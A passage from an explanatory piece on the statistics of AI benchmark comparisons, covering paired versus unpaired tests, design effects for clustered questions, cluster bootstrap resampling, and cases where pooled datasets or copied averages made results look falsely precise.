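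variance of the difference = (variation between questions + variation between runs / runs per question) / number of questions

The variation between runs was usually the larger of the two, so averaging several runs can make a test much more sensitive. The table shows roughly how large an observed difference must be to reach p = 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Difference needed |
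|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Extra runs can't replace extra questions, because they don't change the first term in the formula. A common mistake is to run a test five times and report the spread of the five totals as the margin of error. That spread measures how much the score varies on the same questions, but not how much it would vary on new ones.

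Deswal kept one output per item and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time. This removes most of the randomness, but a harmless rewording of the prompt might still have changed the output.

### Pairs that are not independent

Items that share a question, a passage or a topic tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand of them can contain much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Kotawala shows how large this effect can be with two neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Their scores differed by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a difference of that size reliably. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects, which increases the number required by this factor:

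design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

1 + (859 − 1) × 0.036 ≈ 32

After this correction, the comparison would need 13,621 questions. The test has 12,032, which provided only about as much information as 380 independent questions. The test was too small for six of the nine comparisons between neighboring models, up from four before the correction. The exact numbers depend on how the auditor defines the groups, and an estimate from only 14 groups is rough.

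Grouping doesn't always affect the margin of error much. Lin's 900 questions came in sets of three about the same video, but accounting for this grouping changed the margin by at most 2%.

An auditor can allow for groups by resampling them whole:

1. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep every item in each chosen group, including all its versions, runs and judges' verdicts.
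3. Recalculate the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For EviScope, each group should contain at least all four versions of a question, and perhaps all the questions from the same article, since up to three questions share an article. In ForceBench, four judges scored the same 198 pairs, so the four verdicts on each pair should stay together. Resampling the 792 results individually would make the combined error rate look more certain than it is.

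Pooling different datasets can also produce a misleadingly precise result. Lin first combined three sets of 200 questions, on which frame selection with speech transcripts was 6.5, 4.0 and 3.5 points better than evenly spaced frames. None of these differences was significant alone, but the pooled gain was 4.7 points, with p = 0.0017. Lin then found that the software had added no transcripts in two of the sets, because nobody had made any for those videos. With transcripts added, the differences were +6.5, −6.0 and −9.5 points, and the pooled result was −3.0.

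Another problem with the first set was that Lin had used it to develop the method. On the 1,100 questions outside that set, the original gain shrank to 1.6 points (p = 0.24). Pooling made the estimate more precise but did not reveal that the treatment was missing from two sets or that the third was not a fair test. An auditor should report each dataset separately before combining them, and check that the intended change reached the model.

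### When 49,850 rows contain one result

The most extreme case of dependence is in *RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026), which describes software for deciding whether a change to a RAG system is safe to release. An early test compared RAG Compass, a method for choosing retrieval settings, with a baseline. RAG Compass scored 0.0488 higher, with a confidence interval of zero width. The result seemed extremely precise because the data contained 49,850 rows, from 4,985 examples with 10 random seeds each.

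When Krueger and colleagues reconstructed the data row by row, they found only one unique paired difference. Every row repeated the average difference between the two methods instead of recording how each method did on that example. The researchers had resampled by question, cluster, dataset, seed and several levels at once, but resampling identical rows can only produce the same average again.

They kept the result but marked it inconclusive. Their software now checks that the paired differences vary, and it won't report one resampling analysis under several names. A similar check would be easy to add to any audit. When each outcome is a success or a failure, the difference for an item can only be −1, 0 or 1, so repeated values are normal. But if every row has the same fractional value, someone has almost certainly copied an average down the column.

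Even real item-level results can be uniform for an uninteresting reason. In a later test by the same group, one policy beat another on all 571 examples, but the advantage was about 0.001 on a score that combines quality with cost and speed. The answers were no better, and nearly all of the advantage came from the cost that the researchers had assigned to each policy. A test that only counts wins would make this result look overwhelming.
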